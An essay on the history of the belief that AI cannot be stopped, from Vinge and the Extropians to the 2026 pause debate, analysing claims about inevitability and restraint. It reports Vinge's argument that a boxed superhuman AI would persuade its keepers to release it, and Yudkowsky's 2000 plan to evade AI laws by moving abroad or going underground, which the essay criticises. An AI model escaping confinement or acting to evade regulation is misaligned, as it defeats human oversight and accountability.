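# The belief that AI cannot be stopped, and how it shaped strategy from the Extropians to the pause debate

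## What it means to say a technology cannot be stopped

Since the 1990s, many of the people most concerned with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have believed that somebody will build it whatever they do. Several overlapping communities have shared this belief. The Extropians, technological optimists who gathered on an internet mailing list in the 1990s, hoped to use science to escape ageing and other human limits. Singularitarians, some of whom came from that list, worked to bring about the Singularity, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which they thought the future could not be predicted. Some of them started a small research charity, the Singularity Institute. Its concerns later reached people at OpenAI and Anthropic, now two leading AI companies, and campaigners who want governments to slow or halt AI development.

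These communities have mostly had in mind either transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, or superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive regardless has reason to prepare society for it, or to try to build it first and more safely than a rival would, while someone who thinks people can hold it back has reason to campaign for that and to want a better justification from its builders than inevitability.

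In 2019 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible". The journalist Garrison Lovely, in the newsletter Obsolete, treats the remark as a Silicon Valley mantra. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development within a nine-hour period. Whether these positions conflict depends on what it means to say that a technology cannot be stopped.

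### Three claims

"Inevitable" usually covers three claims, and people switch between them. Eventual arrival is the claim that somebody will build the technology sooner or later unless civilisation collapses. Unilateral futility is the claim that one developer's restraint changes little, because others will build the technology anyway. Coordination pessimism is the claim that nobody can get all the developers who matter to stop or slow down.

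Eventual arrival, unilateral futility and coordination pessimism are separate claims, and any one of them can be true while the other two are false. Suppose only one laboratory on Earth can build a certain engine, its directors would readily agree to stop, and nobody else could catch up for fifty years, though somebody eventually would. Then only eventual arrival is true. Suppose instead that ten firms in one country are racing to build the engine. If one drops out, the other nine carry on, so unilateral futility is true, but the other two claims are false if the country's parliament bans the work and the ban holds for good. Finally, suppose two hostile states each have a programme, and one depends on parts that only the other can make. The dependent state will never agree to stop, so coordination pessimism is true. But the supplier can end both programmes by closing its factory, and if the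 factory stays closed, the engine never arrives.

None of the claims fixes a date. The lone laboratory can move the engine's arrival by half a century even though the arrival is certain. The most sweeping recent statement of inevitability also allows for delay. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for their company Mechanize, which aims to automate whole jobs, that physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled the course of civilisation to a first approximation. They write that people who ban some technologies and push others "will only delay the inevitable". This concession is significant because many advocates of restraint want a delay, to allow time for safety research or for governments to catch up.

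Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, was an early proponent of the claim of eventual arrival. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he argued in 1983 that we could be surer that the Singularity would come than of how it would come. By 1993 he had added that people would stop at nothing to be the first to create superintelligent machines, which is a step towards coordination pessimism.

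The laboratory employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition of July 2026, accept much of unilateral futility. Each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the text quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But the signatories think this pressure can be remedied, since more than 1,200 of them urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone stop. Philstar (2026) reported that Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, saying that rivals would race ahead if one company stopped, but that it would be good to have the option of a joint pause under rules everyone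 could verify. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, had over 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. They want superintelligence prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. That demand seems to have little point if coordination pessimism is true.

### The technological completion conjecture

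The most careful statement of the claim that a technology will eventually arrive comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the former head of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology is one consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

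Bostrom's reason is that withholding funds from one line of research only delays it if science in general continues. Instruments improve and understanding grows until the neglected capability takes very little effort to develop or somebody reaches it by an indirect route.

He also explains how the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort would not reach it. Or people might never develop a technology that is the only route to an important capability, even though they could have developed it and research continues elsewhere. A permanent ban on superintelligence, with the rest of science continuing, could be an exception of this second kind. So one cannot use the conjecture to show that such a ban must fail, because anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed that it will. The ban's supporters should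 worry instead about the point about falling effort, because enforcers would have to keep catching attempts that require less and less effort.

Bostrom allows that funding can bring some capabilities forward, and that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and culture, and on chance. A society that has a capability need not use it. He even allows that a rerun of history might have contained no industrial revolution, only a slow trickle of invention. People who retell the conjecture tend to drop these qualifications. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, omits the words "important basic" and extends the conjecture to every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. This is a much bolder claim than the one Bostrom proposed in 2009.

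The conjecture also does not imply that superintelligence will be built unless we add that superintelligence is possible and that research will continue. Fisher and Severini report that Bostrom thinks it likely that superintelligence is feasible and that present trends in technology will continue, but takes neither for granted. They contrast this probabilistic view with Vinge's view that the transformation was bound to happen.

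### Technological determinism and its critics

These arguments stem from an older dispute about whether people steer technology at all. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Allan Dafoe wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In a February 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that several prominent writers between the 1960s and the 1980s treated technology as something close to an agent. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", with humans as its cogs. Jacques Ellul held that people do choose, but under pressure to choose whatever works efficiently.

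Historians and sociologists of technology replied by studying in detail how technologies such as the bicycle and the aeroplane developed. They found competing visions, dead ends and detours. People made decisions at every stage without knowing what the end result would be. This approach, called social constructivism, became so dominant that teachers in Dafoe's graduate department told him determinism was a straw man that no serious scholar defended.

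Another objection is political. People who think a technology is unavoidable have little reason to demand a vote on it. Dotson (2015) writes that scholars have long recognised determinism's antidemocratic slant, and examines how citizens come to believe that some technologies are obligatory or unavoidable. This objection is a good reason to care who spreads the belief and why, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

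Dafoe accepts the close-up histories but denies that they settle the question. He observes that scholars tend to find choice when they study single decisions and patterns when they study centuries, and that the patterns need explaining too. He imagines scientists who know that wind and thrown stones make waves, and who dismiss a colleague for noticing that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The colleague is right, even though he cannot explain how the Moon does it.

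The mechanism Dafoe proposes for technology is selection by economic and military competition. A group can ignore a new technology until a rival adopts it and gains an advantage. The group must then adopt it too or lose resources to the rival. Dafoe responds to the old saying against determinism, that technology merely opens a door, that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His main example is Japan, whose rulers gave up firearms for roughly two centuries before American steamships appeared in 1853.

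This is a moderate determinism, since it holds only if the technology gives its users a real advantage and they can use that advantage against those who abstain. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, pointed out that Japan could hold out for so long because it was an island. There is some support from political science in *Technological Change and the International System*, where Milner and Solstad argue that leaders speed up the adoption of new technology when competition among states exposes them to attack or coercion. But they study the spread of technologies that already exist. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so the question that matters there is whether competition also guarantees that somebody builds a technology for the first time.

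Dafoe notes that wars are rare, so much of the effect of competition comes from people imagining what a rival might do to them and acting beforehand. If he is right, beliefs about competition are part of how it changes behavior. Fisher and Severini make a similar point about AI, arguing that belief in its transformative future itself creates pressure to get there first. A group could therefore start a race because it was convinced that one was already under way.

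### The replaceability argument

People often argue for unilateral futility by saying that if they do not build a technology, someone else will, so their abstaining makes no difference. Philosophers and economists would call such a developer replaceable. Barnett and colleagues reason this way when they write that the only real choice is to hasten the automation of work "or to wait for others to initiate it in our absence".

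The argument becomes clearer as a formula. For any year *t*,

effect of restraint = P(technology exists by year *t*, if I build) − P(technology exists by year *t*, if I abstain)

where P stands for probability. The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the formula works.

| By the end of | If I build | If I abstain | Effect of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
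| 2031 | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| 2032 | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| 2033 | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| 2034 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Abstaining lowers the chance that the technology exists in 2031 by 15 percentage points, but by 2034 it exists either way. A developer who looks only at 2034 will therefore conclude that abstaining is pointless. Adding up the last column gives an average delay of 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.5 years, or six months. So restraint can delay a technology even when it is true that "someone else will build it". Whether the delay is useful depends on what people would do with the time.

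The hard part of estimating how much delay a developer would cause by abstaining is predicting how everyone else would react. Rivals might hire the developer's staff and attract its investors, which would shorten the delay. They might also slow down once no competitor was close behind, or a government might take the withdrawal as a warning and act on it, which would lengthen the delay. An estimate that removes the developer's own laboratory and holds everything else fixed is therefore incomplete.

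One also cannot add up the delays that developers would cause by quitting individually to find the delay if they all quit. Each of five equally capable laboratories may be right that quitting alone would delay the technology by six months, while all five quitting together might delay it by decades. A small effect for one developer is therefore no evidence for coordination pessimism. The size of the delay is also a separate question from how much a laboratory would lose by quitting. A laboratory that stops alone may ruin itself and still delay the technology, or it may lose very little and cause no delay.

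Dafoe points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that the replaceability argument applies to good work as well as dangerous work. He suggests that if nobody had invested early in making AI safe, the main techniques might have come perhaps two years later, once the market demanded them. He still thinks the investment was a good bet. Someone who uses replaceability to excuse building a dangerous system ought to equally discount the safety research that the system is supposed to make possible.

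### What would count as evidence

Restraint here means deliberately delaying, restricting or redirecting a technology. Delay means that the technology arrives later than it otherwise would. Restriction means that rules or agreements limit who may develop or use it, or for what purposes. Redirection means that people develop a different version of it, or develop several technologies in a different order. All three are compatible with the technology eventually arriving. Dafoe's example of redirection is the seatbelt, which engineers could in principle have had ready before the car. He doubts that such opportunities are common, because somebody has to find two workable paths and foresee where each one leads. Drago is more hopeful in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, and thinks people can choose which technologies to advance.

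That claim is the hardest of the three to test. Evidence for it would be technologies that some people suppressed and others later built, or isolated societies that arrived at the same inventions. Evidence against it would be a feasible and useful technology that stayed unbuilt for a very long time while science advanced. But a believer can always answer "not yet", and Barnett and colleagues say nearly that about human cloning, which they say has been feasible for only about one generation. That is a fair point about cloning, but historical evidence can count against the claim only if the claim gives a date by which the technology should have been built.

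People who believe a technology cannot be stopped can also discard cases that don't fit. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas, writing as criticalmaas, objects to dismissing societies that took unusual technological paths as never properly technological. If only societies that developed a certain set of technologies count as civilisations, then all civilisations converged on that set by definition. Maas would include premodern cases and then debate how much weight each deserves. He adds that the surviving record is biased, because societies that built in wood leave less behind than those that built in stone.

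The natural evidence for unilateral futility is simultaneous invention. Barnett and colleagues collect several examples, including the two telephone filings that reached the patent office on the same day. Such cases suggest that no single inventor was indispensable, but they provide almost no evidence about coordination, because nobody was trying to get all the inventors to stop. Evidence against unilateral futility would be a developer whose withdrawal left a long gap, or whose example the others followed.

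Testing coordination pessimism requires cases in which people tried to restrain a technology. The view gains support when the capable parties made a serious agreement and then broke or evaded it, and loses support when rivals kept to one despite having much to gain by cheating. Barnett and colleagues are right that some successes come easily because a substitute does nearly the same job at nearly the same price. They propose to look instead at technologies that offer large, quick and irreplaceable advantages. Hindsight can distort that test, since any technology that people managed to restrain can look afterwards like one that nobody badly wanted. Avoiding this requires asking what the people involved expected to gain before they knew how the attempt at restraint would end.

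## The plan to build AI before nanotechnology, 1993 to 2001

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge presented his idea of the Singularity at a NASA-backed symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. The mathematician Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued that machines could not think as people do. A few researchers suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most of their colleagues thought, in which case the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge thought that if any of them were right, hardware would improve for a while and then level off, and nothing would ever "wake up". He therefore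 made his claim of inevitability conditional: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will".

He based the conditional claim on competition. He argued that advances in automation give their owners an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so passing a law against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He wrote that progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

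Vinge made two claims here but argued for only one. The advantages of automation explain why a ban in a single country would fail (unilateral futility), but not why a ban in every country would fail (coordination pessimism). Under a worldwide ban, the "someone else" would have to be cheating, and their chances would depend on how much equipment the work takes and who is looking for it. Vinge discussed neither factor, and the only such bans he mentioned came from fiction.

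Another part of Vinge's paper gives a stronger reason to think a ban would fail. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought people were already pursuing the third, mostly without recognising it, whenever they made information easier to reach. A worldwide ban would have to close all four routes, and it is hard to see how a government could forbid the third without forbidding ordinary computing. Vinge gave the number of routes as a reason to expect the Singularity, but did not use it to argue that bans would fail.

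Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology, had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines or bind them with rules. Vinge replied that a confined mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would soon persuade them to release it. He also argued that competition would undermine the rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than an unrestricted one, and competitors would build the unrestricted one.

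Vinge thought the Singularity might lead to human extinction, but he believed people could still influence how it began. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and admitted that people might not know which nudge was the right one. He wanted more attention to projects that combined people with computers, but did not propose cutting back AI research.

### The Extropians and the Singularitarians

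People discussed Vinge's idea at length on the Extropians' mailing list, but the economist Robin Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that such conversations wandered too widely to examine any one point critically. He invited 34 people to comment on the idea, including Drexler, Nick Bostrom, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could join the argument on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Most of the dispute was about how quickly superhuman intelligence would transform the world, and whether human beings could understand anything about what came afterwards. Participants paid much less attention to whether people ought to prevent it.

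One of the invited commentators was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who turned nineteen during the debate. The following spring, in *LIST*, a message of 5 April to the Extropians, he announced his own list for Singularitarians, which would open on 11 April (Yudkowsky, 1999). He called the Extropians list its parent, and described the Extropians as very intelligent people who liked spectacular technology, anarcho-capitalist ethics and heated debates about policy in the remote future. He also reported three standing complaints about the Extropians list: there was too little talk of what to do now, the people talking had no resources to do anything, and too many of the posts were poor.

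The new list was for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. Yudkowsky would approve each member himself. Singularitarians had plenty of brains but little money, so he was willing to relax his standards for any millionaire who showed slight interest. Members could not discuss ethics in general or whether a future was desirable in principle, except briefly when opposing a specific proposal. He considered these questions legitimate but referred them to the Extropians, so the people trying to build AI were not supposed to debate on their own list whether they should build it.

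### "Absolutely contingent"

The announcement prompted an Extropian named Lyle Burkhead to ask whether the Singularity was inevitable, whatever any particular person did. If so, a list devoted to hurrying it along might seem unnecessary.

In *Re*, a reply of 8 April, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Singularity "absolutely contingent" and gave grey goo, tiny self-copying machines that consume everything around them, as an example of what might prevent it. But he added that the Singularity would eventually occur if even a few people survived, and that if it did not occur, somebody would eventually destroy the planet. He saw "no realistic stable states except those two".

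Despite the word "contingent", this is the claim of eventual arrival, in a stronger form than usual. The usual version makes an exception for the collapse of civilisation, but Yudkowsky thought a collapse would only delay the Singularity and that only human extinction would prevent it. He did not accept unilateral futility, at least about his own efforts, since he thought a small group could affect which of the two endings came first. He also assumed coordination pessimism without stating it. If governments could agree to forbid both superintelligence and the means of destroying the planet, and could make the agreement last, a world with neither would be a third stable state.

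The second half of his answer makes the matter urgent. Someone could wait for the Singularity if they believed only that it would come eventually, but not if they believed that destruction would come unless the Singularity came first.

Winning a race can mean running faster or slowing the other runner, however. Suppose that in any year the Singularity has a probability *s* of happening and destruction has a probability *d*, and that these stay the same until one of them happens. Then

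chance that the Singularity comes first = *s* / (*s* + *d*)

Suppose, to take invented figures, that the yearly chance of building AI (*s*) and the yearly chance of destruction (*d*) are both 2%. The chance that AI comes first is then one half. Doubling *s* to 4% or halving *d* to 1% would raise it to two thirds. So the belief in two stable states gives no reason to prefer building AI sooner over making destruction less likely. To justify a programme of building AI, Yudkowsky also needed to think that holding back the destructive technology was hopeless, or at least much harder than speeding up AI.

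### Nanotechnology as the deadline

Yudkowsky did think so, and he soon published a strategy based on that belief, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). On 1 January 2000, he gave the Extropians its web address and a target date of 2010 in *SITE* (2000). The plan covers topics from programming languages to tax law. Its aim was to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesign itself until it was more intelligent than anyone.

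The threat Yudkowsky saw was nanotechnology, in the form of Drexler's proposed machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He feared deliberate war with such machines, or "nanowar", more than an accident with grey goo. He expected powerful organisations to rush to develop the military uses, deny the technology to everyone else, and then use it for blackmail or attack. He argued that nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made war between their owners unlikely, and that nanoweapons would lack them. He thought a nanowar would probably kill most of humanity, and perhaps all of it.

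He admitted that he found it difficult to picture the descent into war in any detail, and that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through or what it could do at each stage. He relied on a few essays and a discussion on the Extropians list for the danger itself, which is thin support for the premise on which the whole schedule depended.

He set the schedule using what he called CRNS dates, short for "current rate, no Singularity". A CRNS date is an estimate of when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace, nobody made a special effort, and no other technology on the list arrived first to speed it up. The date for AI, for example, assumes that nobody has computers built with nanotechnology.

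| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 |
| Superhuman AI | 2020 |
| Uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) | 2040 |

These were "best guesses", and Yudkowsky gave a range for the first. He started from a forecast of 2015 that *Wired* had attributed to Drexler in 1995, and put a 95% chance on nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012. He then moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier because of reports of breakthroughs and large investments.

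On these figures, AI would arrive ten years after nanotechnology, and uploading thirty years after. Yudkowsky thought AI was fairly easy to invest in and accelerate, so a determined effort could make up the ten years. He thought uploading was harder to accelerate, and it was much further behind. He therefore chose AI and wanted it finished by 2010, preferably by 2005. Some people on the lists preferred uploading because a mind that began as a human might be kinder than one that began as a program. He answered that fighting over the two routes would make both less likely and nanowar more likely.

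Yudkowsky also planned how to organise the work around the deadline. He thought a private team would be too slow, so he proposed to give the basic AI software away and let volunteers and businesses improve it, as they had with Linux. He rejected venture capital because by the time a company went public "the planet will probably have fried". He also worried that somebody might patent a method the project needed, since patents last twenty years. He guessed that about $100,000 would start the work, but that beating nanotechnology might take hundreds of millions. After he helped to found the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a notice that much of the plan was obsolete, though it did not withdraw the deadline. He now thought that a private team might build a seed AI with fewer resources.

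His haste also affected his attitude to safety. He wrote "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity people got. He most feared that the directors of the future institute would lose their nerve at the last moment or demand unworkable rules for the AI. He wanted precautions in its design, but he wanted the person who understood the AI best to decide, because he assumed that person would be unlikely to do anything suicidal with it. A few years later, he saw the design of a safe AI as the central problem.

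He also had plans in case nanotechnology came first. People could design survival stations in advance and launch them into space before the war started. They could also design a crude seed AI to run on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. He even considered a nuclear war, which he thought would set humanity back by ten to fifty years and then leave it facing the same race, so he suggested storing knowledge of AI in Australia for the survivors. The belief that AI would eventually arrive clearly affected this last plan, because someone who thought a nuclear war might end AI research for good would have had no reason to store that knowledge.

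All of these measures were ways to survive nanotechnology or overtake it rather than hold it back. While discussing the spread of AI through the economy, Yudkowsky stated a general rule: "Attempting to suppress a technology only inflicts more damage." He gave no examples to support it. A few months later the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed the opposite, that people give up research on nanotechnology and certain other technologies altogether. Another of Yudkowsky's rules was to assume that at least one person in a large group will do whatever you are afraid of. That assumption is sensible for keeping a secret, but less convincing for a military programme, which needs money, laboratories and the cooperation of many people.

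### Keeping out of politics, and out of reach

Yudkowsky mostly advised staying out of politics. One of his rules was "Don't meddle", which meant not getting drawn into social or political problems, however much they annoyed you. He borrowed the reasoning from Dan Clemmensen, another of Hanson's invited commentators. Clemmensen held that existing society was good enough to reach the Singularity, that small reforms would hardly change the date, and that the upheaval from large ones would delay it. Someone who accepted this view and had ten years to save the world would not spend them on reform.

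Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to publicity. No group yet opposed the Singularitarians directly, and he wanted to avoid creating one. He planned to look for programmers and rich sympathisers in Silicon Valley in the early stages, and to address the general public only when he had to or had the resources for a public fight. He thought that perhaps the project should reach the Singularity without becoming a matter of public policy, if it could. His colleagues would quietly rent a supercomputer to run the final program.

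He saw that this raised an ethical question about leaving ordinary people out, but he called the question "somewhat moot". He argued that the idea of the Singularity was so powerful that someone else would spread it if his group didn't, and everybody would find out eventually. This is the replaceability argument again, used here to excuse silence. It is not a good argument, because a project's builders may still owe people a say beforehand, even if those people will hear about it from somebody else, possibly when it is too late to object.

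Yudkowsky probably had reasons besides the deadline for avoiding politics, and might have avoided it even with much more time. He distrusted power in general, and wrote that in his experience other people used it to ruin one's life. He also thought the design of the AI was a question for engineers, and that no board, government or worldwide vote should be able to overrule them.

He still expected some opposition. He thought a complete and enforceable ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue, but he could imagine laws inconvenient enough to drive the project out. He advised opposing such laws and, if they passed, evading them. The project should keep copies of its materials in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. It should also be able to go underground, with anonymous programmers sending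 in work encrypted with PGP. He had already dropped a plan to run the AI across the internet on thousands of ordinary computers, largely because such a public effort would have been a tempting target for regulators.

All of this follows from the two-state belief. If the only alternative to the Singularity is the end of the world, then a law that stops the project brings the end of the world closer, and hardly any such law could be worth obeying. The argument is valid, so much depended on whether the premise was true.

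Being ready to leave was also meant to prevent a ban. Yudkowsky saw a slight chance that legislators would hold back if it was absolutely clear that a ban would only send the project overseas. Vinge had predicted that any country that banned AI would lose it to someone else, and Yudkowsky was volunteering to be that someone. If enough developers prepare to move, national bans really will fail, but the developers will have helped make the prediction true.

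### The decision rule

An appendix to the plan explains how to choose between actions, a skill that Yudkowsky called navigation. List the possible futures, and estimate how likely each future is under each action and how good or bad it would be. Then multiply the two numbers for each future, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. This is the standard rule of expected value:

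value of an action = sum over all futures of (probability of the future, given the action × value of the future)

He illustrated it with two actions. The first has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity. The second has a 20% chance of leading to nanowar and a 45% chance of leading to the Singularity. The chance that neither happens is 20% under the first action and 35% under the second.

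These figures alone don't determine which action is better, because he attached no values to the outcomes. Suppose the Singularity is worth 1, "neither" is worth 0, and nanowar is worth −*w*, where a larger *w* means a worse war. Then the first action is worth 0.50 − 0.30*w* and the second is worth 0.45 − 0.20*w*.

| Value of nanowar | First action | Second action | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
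| −0.2 | 0.44 | 0.41 | First |
| −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Equal |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Second |
| −5 | −1.00 | −0.55 | Second |

The second action lowers the chance of a Singularity by five percentage points and the chance of nanowar by ten. It is the better choice only if nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. Yudkowsky would presumably have chosen it in his own example, since his first rule was not to lose permanently. The rule supported racing to build AI only because he believed that faster AI would also reduce the chance of nanowar.

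The example also fits awkwardly with what he had told Burkhead. If the only stable states are the Singularity and destruction, then the "neither" cases must eventually end in one or the other. Suppose that nanowar kills everyone and that a fraction *q* of the undecided cases end in the Singularity. The chance of a Singularity is then 0.50 + 0.20*q* under the first action and 0.45 + 0.35*q* under the second, so the second is better whenever *q* is more than one third. How bad nanowar is no longer matters, because with only two possible endings the best action is the one that makes the better ending more likely. The choice depends instead on *q*, and someone who thinks an undecided world has a fair chance of reaching the Singularity should be willing to wait.

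Yudkowsky said that he never did the arithmetic. He thought it enough to get the quantities right to within a factor of ten or so, and warned that the method was the wrong one whenever small changes in the assumptions altered the answer. He did draw a useful lesson from it, that an action's importance depends on how far it shifts the probabilities, not on how high they already are. The lesson applies equally to restraint, so a treaty that lowered the chance of nanowar from 30% to 20% would matter as much as an AI project that did the same.

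His example also has no separate entry for an AI that turns out badly. Counting every superhuman AI as a success makes building one sooner look better than it would if some were counted as disasters. Seven years earlier, Vinge had named human extinction as a possible result of the Singularity.

### The deadline passes

Yudkowsky's even-odds date for the nanotechnology he feared was 2010, and his 95% range ended in 2020. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose molecular assembler, and there has been no nanowar. AI did not reach the Singularity by either date, but it has advanced much further than Drexler's machines, which Yudkowsky had expected to come first.

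Nanotechnology was supposed to arrive too soon for politics to deal with the danger. It did not arrive by the predicted dates, even though there was no ban or treaty to stop it and no seed AI to guard against it. The missed dates don't show that it will never arrive, but they undermine the plan, because the case for hurrying depended on nanotechnology coming soon. If Yudkowsky's CRNS date for nanotechnology had been 2060, AI would have been forty years ahead in his own table without any special effort. He would then have had no reason to rush the design of the AI, and much less reason to prepare to evade the law.

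## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies, 2000

While Yudkowsky was planning to build AI before nanotechnology arrived, Bill Joy wanted people to stop developing nanotechnology. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. His essay *Why the future doesn't need us* was the cover story of the April 2000 issue of Wired, a magazine better known for celebrating digital technology.

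Joy had once found the idea of inevitability soothing. In the 1980s he read Drexler on nanotechnology and decided that enormous progress was possible and perhaps inevitable, so he felt less pressure to solve problems in the present. Physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work. In autumn 1998 the inventor Ray Kurzweil convinced him that intelligent robots might arrive soon, and the following summer a physicist told him that molecular-scale electronics was now practical.

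### The argument for relinquishment

Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics share a danger that bombs lack, because an engineered virus, a microscopic machine or a robot might replicate itself. He treated AI as part of robotics. He expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030, and thought it would be a small step from one such robot to a robot species.

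He also thought the new technologies would let far more people cause a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and germ and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. The new technologies would need no large facilities or rare materials, and he wrote that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them".

Joy considered and rejected two other remedies. One was to settle in space, but he thought the dangers would probably follow people there. The other was to build defences, such as Drexler's proposed immune system of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy feared that such a system might attack the living world it was meant to protect. He told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that a defence against engineered viruses would have to stop every one of them, including those nobody had seen before.

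That left relinquishment, Joy's term for limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He did not list the research he wanted to end.

Joy's main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. International bans on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993, though the Soviet Union secretly violated the 1972 ban. Joy's account of the American decision includes a good reply to the claim that unilateral restraint is futile. These weapons took enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy, so a country that created them would make it easier for its enemies to get them. The replaceability argument doesn't account for the possibility that a leading developer who abstains may delay its rivals as well as itself, because they can no longer copy its results.

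Joy admitted that relinquishment would be hard to verify. Inspectors would have to visit companies and search computer networks on an unprecedented scale, which would threaten privacy and trade secrets. He wanted new legal protection for those secrets and an ethical oath for scientists, who would have to report violations even at high personal cost. He thought that the more forbidden work resembled permitted work, the harder verification would be. He considered nuclear weapons an easier case because their military uses were reasonably separate from the commercial ones and tests release radioactivity.

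### Objections that depend on inevitability

Most readers whose responses appeared in Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000) welcomed Joy's warning. This disappointed an Extropian who counted 85 of them in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to the mailing list. Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that people would never agree to give up advanced technology without a disaster first, so only a worldwide totalitarian regime could seriously delay it. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, thought new technology already faced plenty of restraints, and more often wondered how to speed it up.

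Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropy Institute, wrote the Extropians' formal reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, arguing that six billion people would not give up technologies that offered such large medical, material and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect, so he saw no way to stop every company, government and hidden group from working on these technologies.

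This is coordination pessimism, and More drew a stronger conclusion from it than unilateral futility. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to the hateful and the power-hungry. He concluded that open societies should speed up to develop defences first. However, his nuclear example doesn't support a chance of practically zero. Nuclear weapons have spread to only a handful of states, so controls on them have partly worked.

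Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers but not about the remedy. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he called nanotechnology "the inevitable result of a persistent trend toward miniaturization". Many separate projects were making things smaller for different reasons, so there was no central programme to cancel. He added that giving up technological progress would be economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations.

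The point about many projects is a good reason to expect ever smaller devices, but it does not show that anyone must build devices that copy themselves in the wild. The point about economic suicide applies mainly to those who stop while others continue.

### Objections that would survive a workable ban

Max More would have opposed relinquishment even if some authority could enforce it everywhere. He described ageing and death as an extinction that happens one person at a time, and thought it indefensible to hold back technologies that might end it. He valued knowledge and progress so highly that he might have rejected relinquishment even if it improved humanity's chances of survival. Kurzweil made a similar argument, asking whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled because terrorists might misuse the same methods.

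This objection assumes that restraint can work, at least for a time, since a ban leads to deaths only if it delays a cure. More could answer that a partial ban would delay cures in the countries that obeyed it without stopping dangerous work elsewhere. But he would then concede that restraint affects when technologies arrive, and would have to weigh the lives lost to delay against the risk of catastrophe. More also compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. The comparison is unfair because Joy was not relying on a tiny probability: he cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more.

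Michael Dertouzos, who headed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, objected that nobody can judge a technology's consequences in advance. His MIT Technology Review column *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) gives the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, which its sponsors built to avoid buying expensive computers for their contractors. He added that people could not agree even in hindsight whether cars had been good for society. Dertouzos wanted research to continue until the fears were based on more than imagination.

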